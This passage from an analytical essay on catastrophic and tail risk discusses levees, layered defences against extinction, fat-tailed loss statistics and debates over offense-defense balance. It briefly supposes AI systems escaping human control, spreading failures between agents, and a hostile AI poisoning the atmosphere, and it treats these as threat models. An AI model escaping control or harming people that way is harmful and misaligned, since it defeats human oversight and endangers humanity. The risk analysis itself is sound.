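Here too, firms have too little reason to pay for safety that mostly benefits others. In a simulated network of 200 firms, Nagaraj and Lee found that requiring each firm to adopt the level of prevention best for the whole network reduced expected harm by 39 per cent. The gap between the level firms chose and the level best for the network was largest for the most connected firms.

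### The levee effect

Defences change how the people they protect behave, as well as how attackers behave. One example is what geographers call the levee effect. A levee, an embankment that holds back a river or the sea, stops frequent small floods, so people build more on the land behind it. The rare flood that gets past the levee then does more damage than any flood did before.

Suppose a town has a 10 per cent chance each year of a flood costing $100 million. A levee reduces the chance to 1 per cent, but after decades of building behind it, a flood would cost $500 million. Expected damage has fallen from $10 million to $5 million a year. But if the town could recover from a loss of $100 million and not from one of $500 million, its yearly chance of ruin has risen from zero to 1 per cent.

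New Orleans shows how large such losses can be. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the US Congress authorised a system of levees and floodwalls to protect the city. When Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, the system failed in more than 50 places and water covered about 80 per cent of the city. The disaster destroyed or severely damaged more than 204,000 homes. The levee effect helps to explain why so much had been built behind the levees, though engineers who investigated the failures blamed them mainly on poor design and construction.

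Katrina was a tail loss rather than a case of ruin, because New Orleans was rebuilt. The new defences are meant to withstand a storm surge with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one surge beyond that standard is 26 per cent.

Reliable AI systems could have a similar effect. A hospital whose systems almost never fail has little reason to keep training its staff to work on paper. Dropping the training saves money every year but leaves the hospital less prepared if the systems fail for a month. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend developing independent backups, alternative communications and procedures for working under degraded conditions before a crisis. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that shutting down critical infrastructure might be the only way to contain an AI system that people no longer control. A country can use that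 option only if its people can survive the shutdown, so the paper calls for plans to supply food and water, probably on a national scale.

### Three layers of defence against extinction

The case against detection is weaker for human extinction than for bank payments. A payment can become irreversible in a second, before anyone responds. Extinction would probably take much longer, and people could interrupt it at several points.

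Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide these opportunities into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. Response makes it less likely to grow into a global catastrophe. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction. An engineered virus released by terrorists, for example, would have to get past the efforts to stop its release, then past the efforts to contain the outbreak, and finally reach even isolated groups or stop the survivors from recovering. (Prevention here is broader than in Nagaraj and Lee's model, where it means removing the ability to take one particular action.)

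The chance of extinction is the product of three probabilities:

chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes global × chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction

*Defense in depth*, an online encyclopedia entry, explains that halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total. But the three layers have very different effects on average damage. Suppose the probabilities over a decade are 10 per cent, 10 per cent and 1 per cent. Suppose also that a contained catastrophe costs $1 trillion and a global one that humanity survives costs $20 trillion.

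| Change | Expected damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $288 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Prevention halves the first probability | $144 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Response halves the second | $194 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Resilience halves the third | $289 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

Prevention and response lower both expected damage and the chance of extinction. Resilience halves the chance of extinction but slightly raises expected damage, because some catastrophes that would have ended humanity now count as recoverable losses. A government that judged defences by expected damage alone would therefore spend nothing on resilience.

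Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't establish this by itself, since halving one may cost far more than halving another. The conclusion is more convincing if the first improvements to each layer are the cheapest, because a neglected layer then offers good value. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn about conditions, such as bad global governance, that weaken the defences without directly threatening extinction.

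### Defences that lower both measures

Broad protection against disease is probably the best example of a defence that reduces both average damage and the chance of ruin. If cases double every five days and surveillance finds an outbreak 20 days earlier, the response begins with one sixteenth as many cases. Earlier detection helps against both ordinary epidemics and the worst ones, and it can work without knowing in advance which disease will appear.

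Protective equipment works on the rate of spread. In a simple model, the share S of a population that an epidemic eventually infects satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−RS)

where R is the average number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 2, the epidemic infects about 80 per cent of people. If masks and cleaner air reduce R to 0.9, one initial case leads to about ten cases in total and the outbreak dies out. Nagaraj and Lee use the same equation for failures that spread between AI agents. With R at 2, splitting the agents into 16 isolated groups limits a failure that starts in one place to about 5 per cent of them, though a failure that starts in every group could still reach 80 per cent.

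The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures against biological attacks at different layers of defence. Screening DNA orders and customers helps prevent attacks, while vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment help with the response. These supplies would also reduce deaths in many outbreaks not caused by an attack.

Built-in delays can make detection useful against irreversible acts. A bank that holds large payments for a day has time to cancel a fraudulent one, so Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that review comes too late no longer applies. They do recommend separate confirmation for large batches of irrevocable payments. In the example of the 100 attempts, suppose a delay allowed review to stop 95 per cent of the irreversible attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The yearly chance of ruin would return to about 0.1 per cent even after attackers had moved to a split of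 80 and 20, and expected damage would still be $0.8 billion. But delays also slow down legitimate users, and they work only where the defender controls the system that carries out the act, so they cannot stop a virus that has already been released.

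## Can past attacks tell us the size of the tail or the chance of ruin?

Most attacks on record did limited damage. Whether that is reassuring depends on how heavy the tail of losses is, because most of the damage may come from attacks so rare that a short record misses them. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent α above 1, the most costly fraction p of attacks accounts for this share of expected damage:

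share = p × ES_p/mean = p^(1 − 1/α)

If α is 1.1, the worst one in a thousand attacks do about 53 per cent of all the damage. A record of 100 attacks has a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them, and the average loss in such a record will usually be less than half the true average. If α is 2, the worst one in a thousand do only about 3 per cent of the damage, so missing them has little effect on the average.

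Smaller attacks still help analysts estimate α. With n attacks, the standard error of the usual estimate is about α/√n, so an estimate of 1.1 from 100 attacks would have a range of roughly 0.9 to 1.3. But over that range, the average loss runs from about four times the smallest loss to infinity. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) reports that when α is about 1.13, an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. The paper recommends estimating quantities such as α instead of the average.

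### Wars and the long peace

Wars have left the longest record. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. For the 331 that killed more than 25,000, they estimated an exponent of about 0.67. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite average, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than there are. They therefore converted each death toll Y into

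Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest toll in the analysis and H is the world's population. A toll of 73 million, their figure for the Second World War, hardly changes, but a war that killed everyone would have an infinite Z. They fitted the tail to the converted figures and then converted the results back. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to today's population, the estimated true average is 37 million deaths, about twice the 18 million in the record. Other thresholds gave ratios from 1.9 to 2.9.

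This work is part of a dispute about the "long peace", the absence of war between great powers since 1945. The psychologist Steven Pinker had described it, along with other declines in violence, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Cirillo and Taleb point out that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have started 93 years apart on average, and that the gaps typically differ from this average by 114 years. Sixty years without one is therefore weak evidence of change. At this point in the paper, they say the data are evidence neither for nor against a structural change in violence, but in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) Taleb goes further and states that the risk has not been decreasing. The gaps alone can't support that claim, because the record is also too short to rule out a decrease.

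Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the record is consistent with the underlying frequency and size of wars staying the same since 1823. Wars in the largest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, broke out about every 6 years until 1939 and about every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars but gave each a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. Of these simulated histories, 62 per cent contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The recent pattern would have to continue for about another century to be distinguishable from luck. If the underlying frequency and size of wars have not changed, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

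A test based on so few large wars could easily miss a real improvement. Clauset accepts this and concludes only that any change can't have been dramatic.

Pinker accepts that war deaths are heavy-tailed, and bases his case largely on causes. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, he notes that conquest has almost vanished, that conscription and military spending as a share of GDP have fallen, and that the conditions that usually predict military disputes have become rarer. These trends are better evidence of change than the quiet years are, but Clauset points out that they can reverse, since alliances can unravel and democracies can fail.

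The forum post *No peace in our time?* argues that a larger population should suffer larger wars if people are as violent as before. Using an early version of Cirillo and Taleb's figures, it calculates that a war killing 10 million people, scaled to today's population, should occur about once every 37 years, yet no war since 1945 has clearly been that large. The published version of the figures gives an average gap of 52 years. If such wars start at random, the chance of 70 years without one is about 15 per cent with the shorter gap and 26 per cent with the longer one, so the absence of one since 1945 is only mildly surprising. Clauset doubts that wars grow in proportion to population.

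*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds that the gaps between conflicts of the same two states follow a power law, which makes very long gaps normal. The yearly chance of a new conflict then also falls as the peace lasts, roughly in proportion to 1/t after t years. Pinker also finds it hard to believe that 67 years without war between France and Germany were a lucky streak, but under a power law the two countries could have become safer even if the process that produces wars has stayed the same.

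Pinker and Taleb disagree partly about what to measure. Pinker writes that war can become less likely while the worst imaginable war becomes more destructive. He therefore thinks it is meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall, and he agrees with Taleb that no single number can summarise the expected damage of future conflicts.

### Terrorism and biological attacks

Terrorism has a larger record and a lighter tail. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analyses 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The largest, on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next largest. To estimate how surprising it was, Clauset and Woodard removed it from the data, fitted tail models to the remaining attacks with at least 10 deaths, and calculated the chance of at least one attack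 that large over the whole period.

| Tail model | Chance of an attack as large as 11 September | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |

This is the best evidence that analysts can use smaller attacks to recognize the risk of larger ones. Someone who knew only about attacks that killed up to 500 people could have worked out that one killing thousands was a serious possibility.

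But the intervals may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six set-ups, intervals that should have contained that probability 90 per cent of the time did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard accept that there is no clear statistical way to choose between tail models that fit the data but make different predictions about large events.

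Biological attacks provide even less data. Tin and colleagues (2022) counted 33 by terrorists between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total, too few to fit a tail. An engineered disease that spreads from person to person would also differ in kind from an attack with anthrax, which harms only people who come into contact with the spores. Past attacks are a fair guide to what amateurs have managed so far, but they don't reliably indicate what amateurs could do with much better tools.

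### Cyberattacks

Early estimates for cyberattacks suggested a tail almost as heavy as that of war. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found an exponent of 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost in each data breach. At that exponent, doubling the number of breaches would typically multiply the total number of identities lost by about 2.7. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' losses from fraud, errors and system failures.

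The largest cyberattacks have been modest by the standards of natural disasters. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events since 1998 that each cost more than $800 million in 2025 dollars. The two largest, the SoBig and MyDoom worms of 2003 and 2004, cost about $73 billion each and together make up roughly two fifths of the total cost. Fourteen of the 24 happened before 2005. Johansmeyer concludes that cyber catastrophes don't appear to threaten a country's economic existence, though he accepts that a far larger one is possible.

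His figures are rough, as he admits. Many come from popular articles that give no method, and one source's estimates for the 2017 NotPetya attack run from $3 billion to $57 billion. He argues that commercial sources tend to exaggerate, which would strengthen his conclusion about the past. But 25 years without an attack costing $1 trillion is only weak evidence about how often to expect one, especially if AI changes what attackers can do.

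Because large events are scarce, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied smaller ones in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each affected at least two organisations. They measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year, because insured sums don't show the full loss. The exponent was 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. On average, their fits predict an event 100 times as large as the 2023 MOVEit data theft, the biggest in the data, once every 206 years. They estimated that such an event would cost about $200 billion, a loss insurers have survived before in natural disasters.

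That waiting time is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years. It is also an average across fits, and averaging waiting times can hide a high yearly risk. If half the fits gave a wait of 20 years and half gave 400, the average wait would be 210 years, but the average yearly chance would be 2.6 per cent, or once in 38 years. The model also predicts an event ten times as large as MOVEit about every 28 years, but Henderson and colleagues count nine such events in Johansmeyer's list since 1998. They reply that most of the losses on the list came before 2005 and that the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost.

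The table gives all the exponents in the form used for the Pareto distribution above. (Clauset, Clauset and Woodard, and Henderson and colleagues publish a version that is larger by 1.)

| Source | Measure of size | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths in armed conflicts | 0.67 |
| Clauset | Battle deaths in wars between states | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
| Clauset and Woodard | Deaths in terrorist attacks | 1.4 ± 0.1 |
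| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost in data breaches | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Victims of cyber events | 0.74 |

### Do the tails have a limit?

Real losses must have a limit, but researchers disagree about whether anything stops them well before they reach it.

Henderson and colleagues think people's reactions may limit cyberattacks. As news of NotPetya spread, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar limit in yearly death tolls from civil wars between 1946 and 2008. These wars tend to become less intense once they are very large.

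Wars between states do not show this restraint. Clauset, Walter and colleagues find a continuing risk that such wars will escalate, and in armed conflicts generally, deaths are about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. Cirillo and Taleb argue that an ancient war in Italy could not reach Australia, but modern weapons and connections could spread a war everywhere. Their argument weakens the case for any limit based on past experience.

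The choice of limit can change expected damage a great deal. Suppose cyberattacks cost at least $1 million each and have an exponent of 0.7. If every loss above $1 trillion counts as exactly $1 trillion, expected damage is about $210 million per attack. With a limit of $100 trillion, it is about $840 million. No record contains losses anywhere near either limit, so we can't tell from the data which figure is right. For war, the natural limit is the world's whole population, and losing it would be ruin.

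### An empty record of ruin

For human extinction there is no distribution to fit, because it has never happened. Analysts can still ask how high the hazard could be without making this history surprising. If the hazard is h every year, the chance of n years without ruin is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest hazard that the record allows at 95 per cent confidence:

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

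When no ruin has occurred, the statistical *rule of three* gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its annual probability. For the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons, that limit is about 3.7 per cent. A constant hazard that high would make ruin 98 per cent likely within a century, but a hazard of one in a billion also fits the record, so the limit is not a best guess. Lowering it to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 years without ruin. For a technology only five years old, the limit is 45 per cent a year.

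None of the 33 biological attacks can have killed more than nine people. By the same rule, if future attacks resemble these, the chance that a given attack kills ten or more could still be as high as 9 per cent.

A much longer record gives a tighter limit on the risk from natural dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a figure of 1 in 870,000 a year, which matches the result of the same calculation at 90 per cent confidence for the 2 million years that the genus *Homo* has survived. But we can't infer much from that record about dangers that people have only just invented.

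Observer selection is a further problem. Only survivors can look back, so they never find a past ruin that killed everyone, however dangerous their past was. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds with almost no risk of such ruin and 1,000 with a 3 per cent risk each year. After 80 years, only about 87 of the dangerous worlds are left, and historians there find the same empty record as historians in the safe ones.

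If such a historian could equally well be in any of the 1,087 surviving worlds, the chance that hers is dangerous is only 8 per cent, so survival is good evidence of safety. But if she takes it as given that someone in her world is alive to ask, she was certain to find an empty record in either kind of world, and the chance stays at 50 per cent. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is correct. The rule of three treats survival as ordinary evidence, so if the second is correct, even its weak upper limit on the risk is too low.

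### Near misses, causal models and expert forecasts

Near misses offer more data than disasters do. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The hazard equals the yearly rate of such events multiplied by the chance that one ends in ruin. Ten near misses in 80 years would mean a hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year if one in a hundred would normally end in ruin, but 2.5 per cent if one in five would. The record gives only the rate, and governments and firms may keep some near misses secret. Observer selection also lowers the count. If crises arrive at random, with four expected in 80 years, and each has an even chance of ending in ruin, survivors will find only about two in their records, all of which ended well.

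Another method is to multiply the probabilities of the steps in a disaster, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks. This lets analysts use evidence about common steps, such as attackers gaining access to a network. But errors also multiply. If six steps are each twice as likely as an analyst thinks, the estimate is 64 times too low. It will also be too low if attackers find a route missing from the model, and it can be too high if the model leaves out people who would intervene. Estimates of the damage also vary widely. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks* says modelled losses can differ tenfold depending on assumptions about recovery and disruption. A scenario from Lloyd's of London, which Johansmeyer doubts, puts the cost of a cyberattack on the world's financial system at $3.5 trillion over five years, almost 50 times the largest loss in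 his list.

Experts can combine all these kinds of evidence, as participants in the tournament on existential risk did, but their estimates are hard to check. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of extinction over the coming century. That is about 0.18 per cent a year, and a world with that hazard would have an 86 per cent chance of surviving any 80-year period. If one expert had put the hazard at 0.1 per cent a year and another at 1 per cent, 80 years without ruin would favour the lower estimate by only about two to one. Forecasters with good records on common events have shown that they are careful, but not that they can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

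### Estimating each measure from the same record

Measures closer to the worst outcome are usually harder to estimate. Suppose an analyst has data on 100 past attacks, each costing at least $1 million, and that a loss above $1 trillion means ruin. If the analyst estimates α at 1.5, the 95 per cent range is about 1.2 to 1.8.

| Measure | If α is 1.8 | If α is 1.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage per attack | $2.3 million | $6 million | 2.7 |
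| Expected shortfall, worst 5 per cent of attacks | $12 million | $73 million | 6 |
| Chance that an attack causes ruin | 1 in 63 billion | 1 in 16 million | 4,000 |

These ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the Pareto distribution continues to hold for losses far larger than any in the record.

In the table, expected damage seems to have an advantage only when tails are not very heavy. At the exponents estimated for wars and cyberattacks, expected damage is infinite unless someone chooses a maximum loss. Even where expected damage is easy to estimate, that is no reason to care less about ruin.

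Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue that uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution, much as doubts about a pilot's skill are a reason to get off the plane. They limit this to systemic dangers, such as pandemics. The argument is convincing when precaution requires little sacrifice and early action works much better than late action. Pinker objects that money is limited and that overreaction also does harm. He sees worst-case thinking behind the Iraq War and an oversized American military budget.

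Reporting a range avoids false precision and can still guide a decision. In the earlier choice between defences, backup systems allowed $40 billion more damage a year than automatic repair but removed a 10 in a million chance of ruin. If the true reduction could be anywhere from 1 to 100 in a million, the break-even price of ruin lies between $400 trillion and $40 quadrillion, or between $50,000 and $5 million for each person alive. People who put a higher price on ruin than that should choose backups wherever in the range the true reduction lies, and people who put a lower price on it should choose repair. Only those in between need a better estimate of the reduction to decide.

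## How do optimists and pessimists reach opposite verdicts from the same data?

Two analysts can agree on every figure about attacks and still disagree about whether a technology favours offense or defense. The table gives invented one-year figures for three situations, such as the world before and after different technologies spread.

| | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C |
|---|---|---|---|
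| Small losses | $10 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Large attack | 2% chance of $500 billion | 1% chance of $500 billion | 1% chance of $1,500 billion |
| Expected damage | $20 billion | $9 billion | $16 billion |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of years | $210 billion | $104 billion | $301 billion |
| Chance of ruin | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Excluding ruin, situation A has expected damage of 10 + 0.02 × 500 = $20 billion and an expected shortfall, over the worst 5 per cent of years, of 10 + (0.02/0.05) × 500 = $210 billion. The shortfall is higher because a large attack occurs in 2 per cent of all years but in two-fifths of the worst 5 per cent.

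| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | B | C | A |
| Expected shortfall | B | A | C |
| Chance of ruin | C | A | B |

No two situations rank in the same order on all three measures. Moving from A to B halves expected shortfall and cuts expected damage by more than half, but makes ruin ten times as likely. Moving from A to C lowers expected damage and the chance of ruin, but increases losses in the worst years.

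Adding ruin at a finite price gives a single ranking for each price. A and B tie when the price of ruin is

(20 − 9) billion/(0.0001 − 0.00001) = $122 trillion

For comparison, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) puts average world income in 2019 at $16,552 per person, in 2017 dollars and adjusted for price differences between countries. With about 7.8 billion people, that makes roughly $130 trillion a year. Anyone who thinks ruin would be worse than losing one year of world output should therefore prefer A to B. C is better than A whatever price is put on ruin, and better than B once that price exceeds $71 trillion, a little over half a year's output.

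The analysts might also disagree about the figures. If the chance of ruin in B were really 1 in 50,000, A and B would tie at $1.1 quadrillion, or more than eight years of output. Experience would do little to settle the disagreement. A decade has an 82 per cent chance of passing without a large attack in A, and a 90 per cent chance in B or C. After such a decade, people would have seen only the small losses and learned almost nothing about the chance of ruin. C would look safest, even though its worst years are the most expensive.

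A disagreement is about the *measure* if it would disappear once both sides reported the same quantity. It is about *facts* if evidence could in principle settle it, and about *values* if it would remain even after both sides agreed on the facts, as a disagreement about how much weight to give ruin might. Real disputes usually involve more than one of these.

### Does the balance rarely change?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. He relies on three records:

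- *Computing.* The cost of computing power has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, which has put powerful machines in the hands of criminals and terrorists. Yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor grown to endanger a large share of the online economy.
- *War.* Deaths in war per head of population varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.
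- *Biology.* The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable change in how often biological attacks happen or how much harm they do.

Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has the burden of proof. His tentative explanation is that attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect his own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier gives each side less of an advantage than it seems to.

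A related argument is that defenders adapt. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any protection that cost less than the ships it would otherwise lose, so the price of the cheapest good defence limits its losses. This is a sound reply to people who assume that nobody will respond to new weapons. But it works only if a cheap defence exists and arrives before the loss, and a defender who is ruined first cannot adapt.

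Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law and policy, replied to Tabarrok with several objections, including one to using deaths in war as the measure. The offense-defense balance describes how easily one side can achieve something against another, and deaths are at best loosely related to it. Strong defences can even increase deaths by prolonging a war, as they did in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, far more than the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago could have held.

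Another objection is that an attacker needs only a temporary advantage to destroy its victim. Stronger neighbours have conquered or wiped out many societies, and a later return to balance did not help the victims. A long-run average can be accurate and still hide such events almost completely. Suppose an invader kills all one million members of a people when the world's population is 500 million. That adds 200 deaths per 100,000 people to that year's rate, but only 2 per 100,000 a year to the average for the century. O'Keefe and Tabarrok can agree on every death in the record and still draw different conclusions, because one is asking about typical harm to the world and the other about the survival of a particular group.

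O'Keefe also doubts that Tabarrok's explanation would apply to a hostile AI system. Machines do not need breathable air, so an AI system that no longer depended on human labour could poison the atmosphere without needing to defend itself against the same weapon. This disagreement is about facts, namely whether an AI system could build such a weapon, keep itself running without people, and do both before anyone stopped it. Wars between humans provide little evidence on any of these points.

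O'Keefe's last objection was that the worst wars had become deadlier. On his reading of the war-death graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several did in each later century. He added that many pessimists consider the death of everyone far worse than the death of half of humanity, so they care more about the largest wars than about typical ones. A reader answered that when death rates are heavy-tailed, a few large recent wars do not establish a trend. O'Keefe replied that this had moved him significantly away from his view. The trend was a factual claim, so he could change his mind about it without changing his values.

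Other critics point out that even a stable balance between states would not extend to every attacker. Faster-firing guns and knowledge of explosives let one person kill far more people than before. Tabarrok's biological evidence is also too limited to show what small groups could do if AI gave them the skills they now lack.

### Better on average, more likely to end in ruin

One commenter on Tabarrok's argument makes a point that doesn't depend on disputing the history. More powerful technology may widen the spread of outcomes as well as raise the average. A wider spread is dangerous if a society can collapse beyond recovery but can't become permanently safe. A risky technology may then improve the average outcome and still make the society much more likely to be wiped out.

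A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a society's reserves start at u and change at random, with an average gain of μ a year and a standard deviation of σ. If the changes are continuous and follow a normal distribution, the chance that reserves ever reach zero is

e^(−2μu/σ²)

With a starting reserve of u = 100, an average gain of μ = 2 and a standard deviation of σ = 10, the chance of ruin is 1.8 per cent. If a new technology raises the average gain to 3 and the standard deviation to 20, average growth is 50 per cent faster, but the chance of ruin rises to 22 per cent. An optimist who reports average growth and a pessimist who reports the chance of ruin would both be right, so they disagree about which measure to use.

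The same comment concedes that the history of earlier technologies counts against stories of AI disaster. It adds that those who tell such stories have reasons to think AI is different. The historical record justifies asking them for good evidence, but it can't show that their reasons are wrong.

Analysts also have to decide how to combine different conflicts. An essay from The Course Correct describes a hypothetical country that builds impenetrable walls along its borders. The walls stop one neighbour from invading. A second neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them, because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls would prevent that, which makes an attack more attractive.

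For each pair of countries, the essay divides the cost of attack by the cost of defence, does the same with the roles reversed, and multiplies the two ratios. A result above 1 favours defence. In its example, the result is 3 for the first neighbour and 1/50 for the second. The geometric mean is

√(3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.24

which favours offence. The ordinary average of the same two numbers is 1.51, which favours defence, and an analyst who looks only at the most dangerous conflict would report 0.02. The essay leaves open which rule is best. It points out that walls could be a good idea in 99 per cent of a country's possible conflicts and still not be worth building if they let one enemy destroy it.

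### Would faster science do more harm than good?

Clancy asks whether the world would be better off if it paused science for a year. A pause would delay new medicines and higher incomes, but also the start of what he calls the time of perils, when small groups could engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones.

He introduces the comparison with a thought experiment about a parent who can delay the dangerous period by a year and cares equally about a child and a future grandchild. Let d be the extra chance that the child dies in a dangerous year. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so an extra dangerous year costs 2d lifetimes. A year of science improves the grandchild's life by a fraction x through higher income and y through better health. Science is worth the danger if

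2d < x + y

Clancy estimates x at 0.125 per cent and y at 0.261 per cent, so the break-even value of d is about 0.19 per cent.

His full model covers everyone and assumes the benefits of science take an average of 74 years to reach people, while the dangers begin in about 15 years. The break-even point is then 0.15 per cent of added mortality a year, or 0.13 per cent with a more realistic account of health. At 0.15 per cent, engineered pandemics would kill the equivalent of half of humanity about every 320 years.

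To judge whether the danger is that large, Clancy uses forecasts by superforecasters and by experts on biological threats. The first row of the table gives their answers to a question about pandemics, and he inferred the other two rows from several answers.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic kills over 1% of people, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
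| Added yearly chance of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | 18 |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 | 143 |

The experts' estimates are about 20 times as high as the superforecasters' for deaths and about 140 times as high for extinction. The experts' mortality figure is equivalent to a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021 every two and a half years, and the superforecasters' figure to one every 48 years. Both mortality figures are well below the break-even point, so faster science is beneficial on either forecast if extinction is left out.

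Extinction changes this because it would also destroy whatever future humanity might otherwise have. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the world's present welfare. In the version of his model with realistic health, the ordinary net benefit of a year of science is equivalent to about 0.030 years of world welfare on the superforecasters' figures and 0.021 on the experts', or about 11 days and 8 days. A pause is better if

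chance of extinction × value of the future > net benefit of a year of science

Dividing the net benefit by the chance of extinction gives a break-even future of about 19,000 years for the superforecasters and 95 years for the experts. With the simpler account of health, the figures are about 91,000 and 470 years. Under both accounts, the verdicts are:

| Value of humanity's future, in years of present world welfare | Superforecasters' risks | Experts' risks |
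|---|---|---|
| 50 | Faster science | Faster science |
| 1,000 | Faster science | Pause |
| 100,000 | Pause | Pause |

If someone values the future at 1,000 years, their verdict depends on which group is right about the facts, but at 50 or 100,000 years it would be the same either way.

The value of the future depends on facts about how long humanity would last and how well people would live, and also on how much future people count. If people like us continued to exist and incomes grew by 1 per cent a year, the future would be worth 95 years at a discount rate of about 1.4 per cent, and 19,000 years at a rate of about 0.05 per cent.

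A pause might not reduce the danger. Clancy suggests that science could eventually provide good protection against engineered viruses, so faster progress would bring forward the end of the dangerous period as well as its beginning. Better science could also reduce the yearly risk. In his model the dangerous period has an expected length of about 50 years, so a programme that made it start a year earlier would have to cut the yearly chance of extinction by about 2 per cent to compensate. He estimates that a year of progress normally reduces mortality from natural causes by only 0.26 per cent. Optimists and pessimists would still disagree about what science can achieve even if they used the same measure and placed the same value on future people.

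### How the tournament produced its forecasts

The forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. As *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes, 169 people took part over four months. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. They went through four stages:

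1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and then revised them.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions and revised their forecasts again.
4. Each merged group saw another group's forecasts and arguments before making its final revisions.

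The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't reward accuracy about 2100 in the same way, so for some questions they rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. This encourages people to understand opposing views, but it can't show which view is correct.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither side materially changed the other's views in the debate. Participants had months to share arguments and a financial reason to do it well, so they are unlikely to have disagreed only because one side hadn't heard the other's case.

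The figures for engineered pandemics are less solid than the size of the tournament suggests. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological threats. The participants also did not directly forecast the added mortality that Clancy needed, so he had to assume, for example, that a pandemic killing between 1 and 10 per cent of people would kill 2 per cent on average, and that a larger one short of extinction would kill 20 per cent. These assumptions may account for some of the 140-fold difference over extinction. But the two groups clearly differ least about the mildest outcome in the table and most about the worst.

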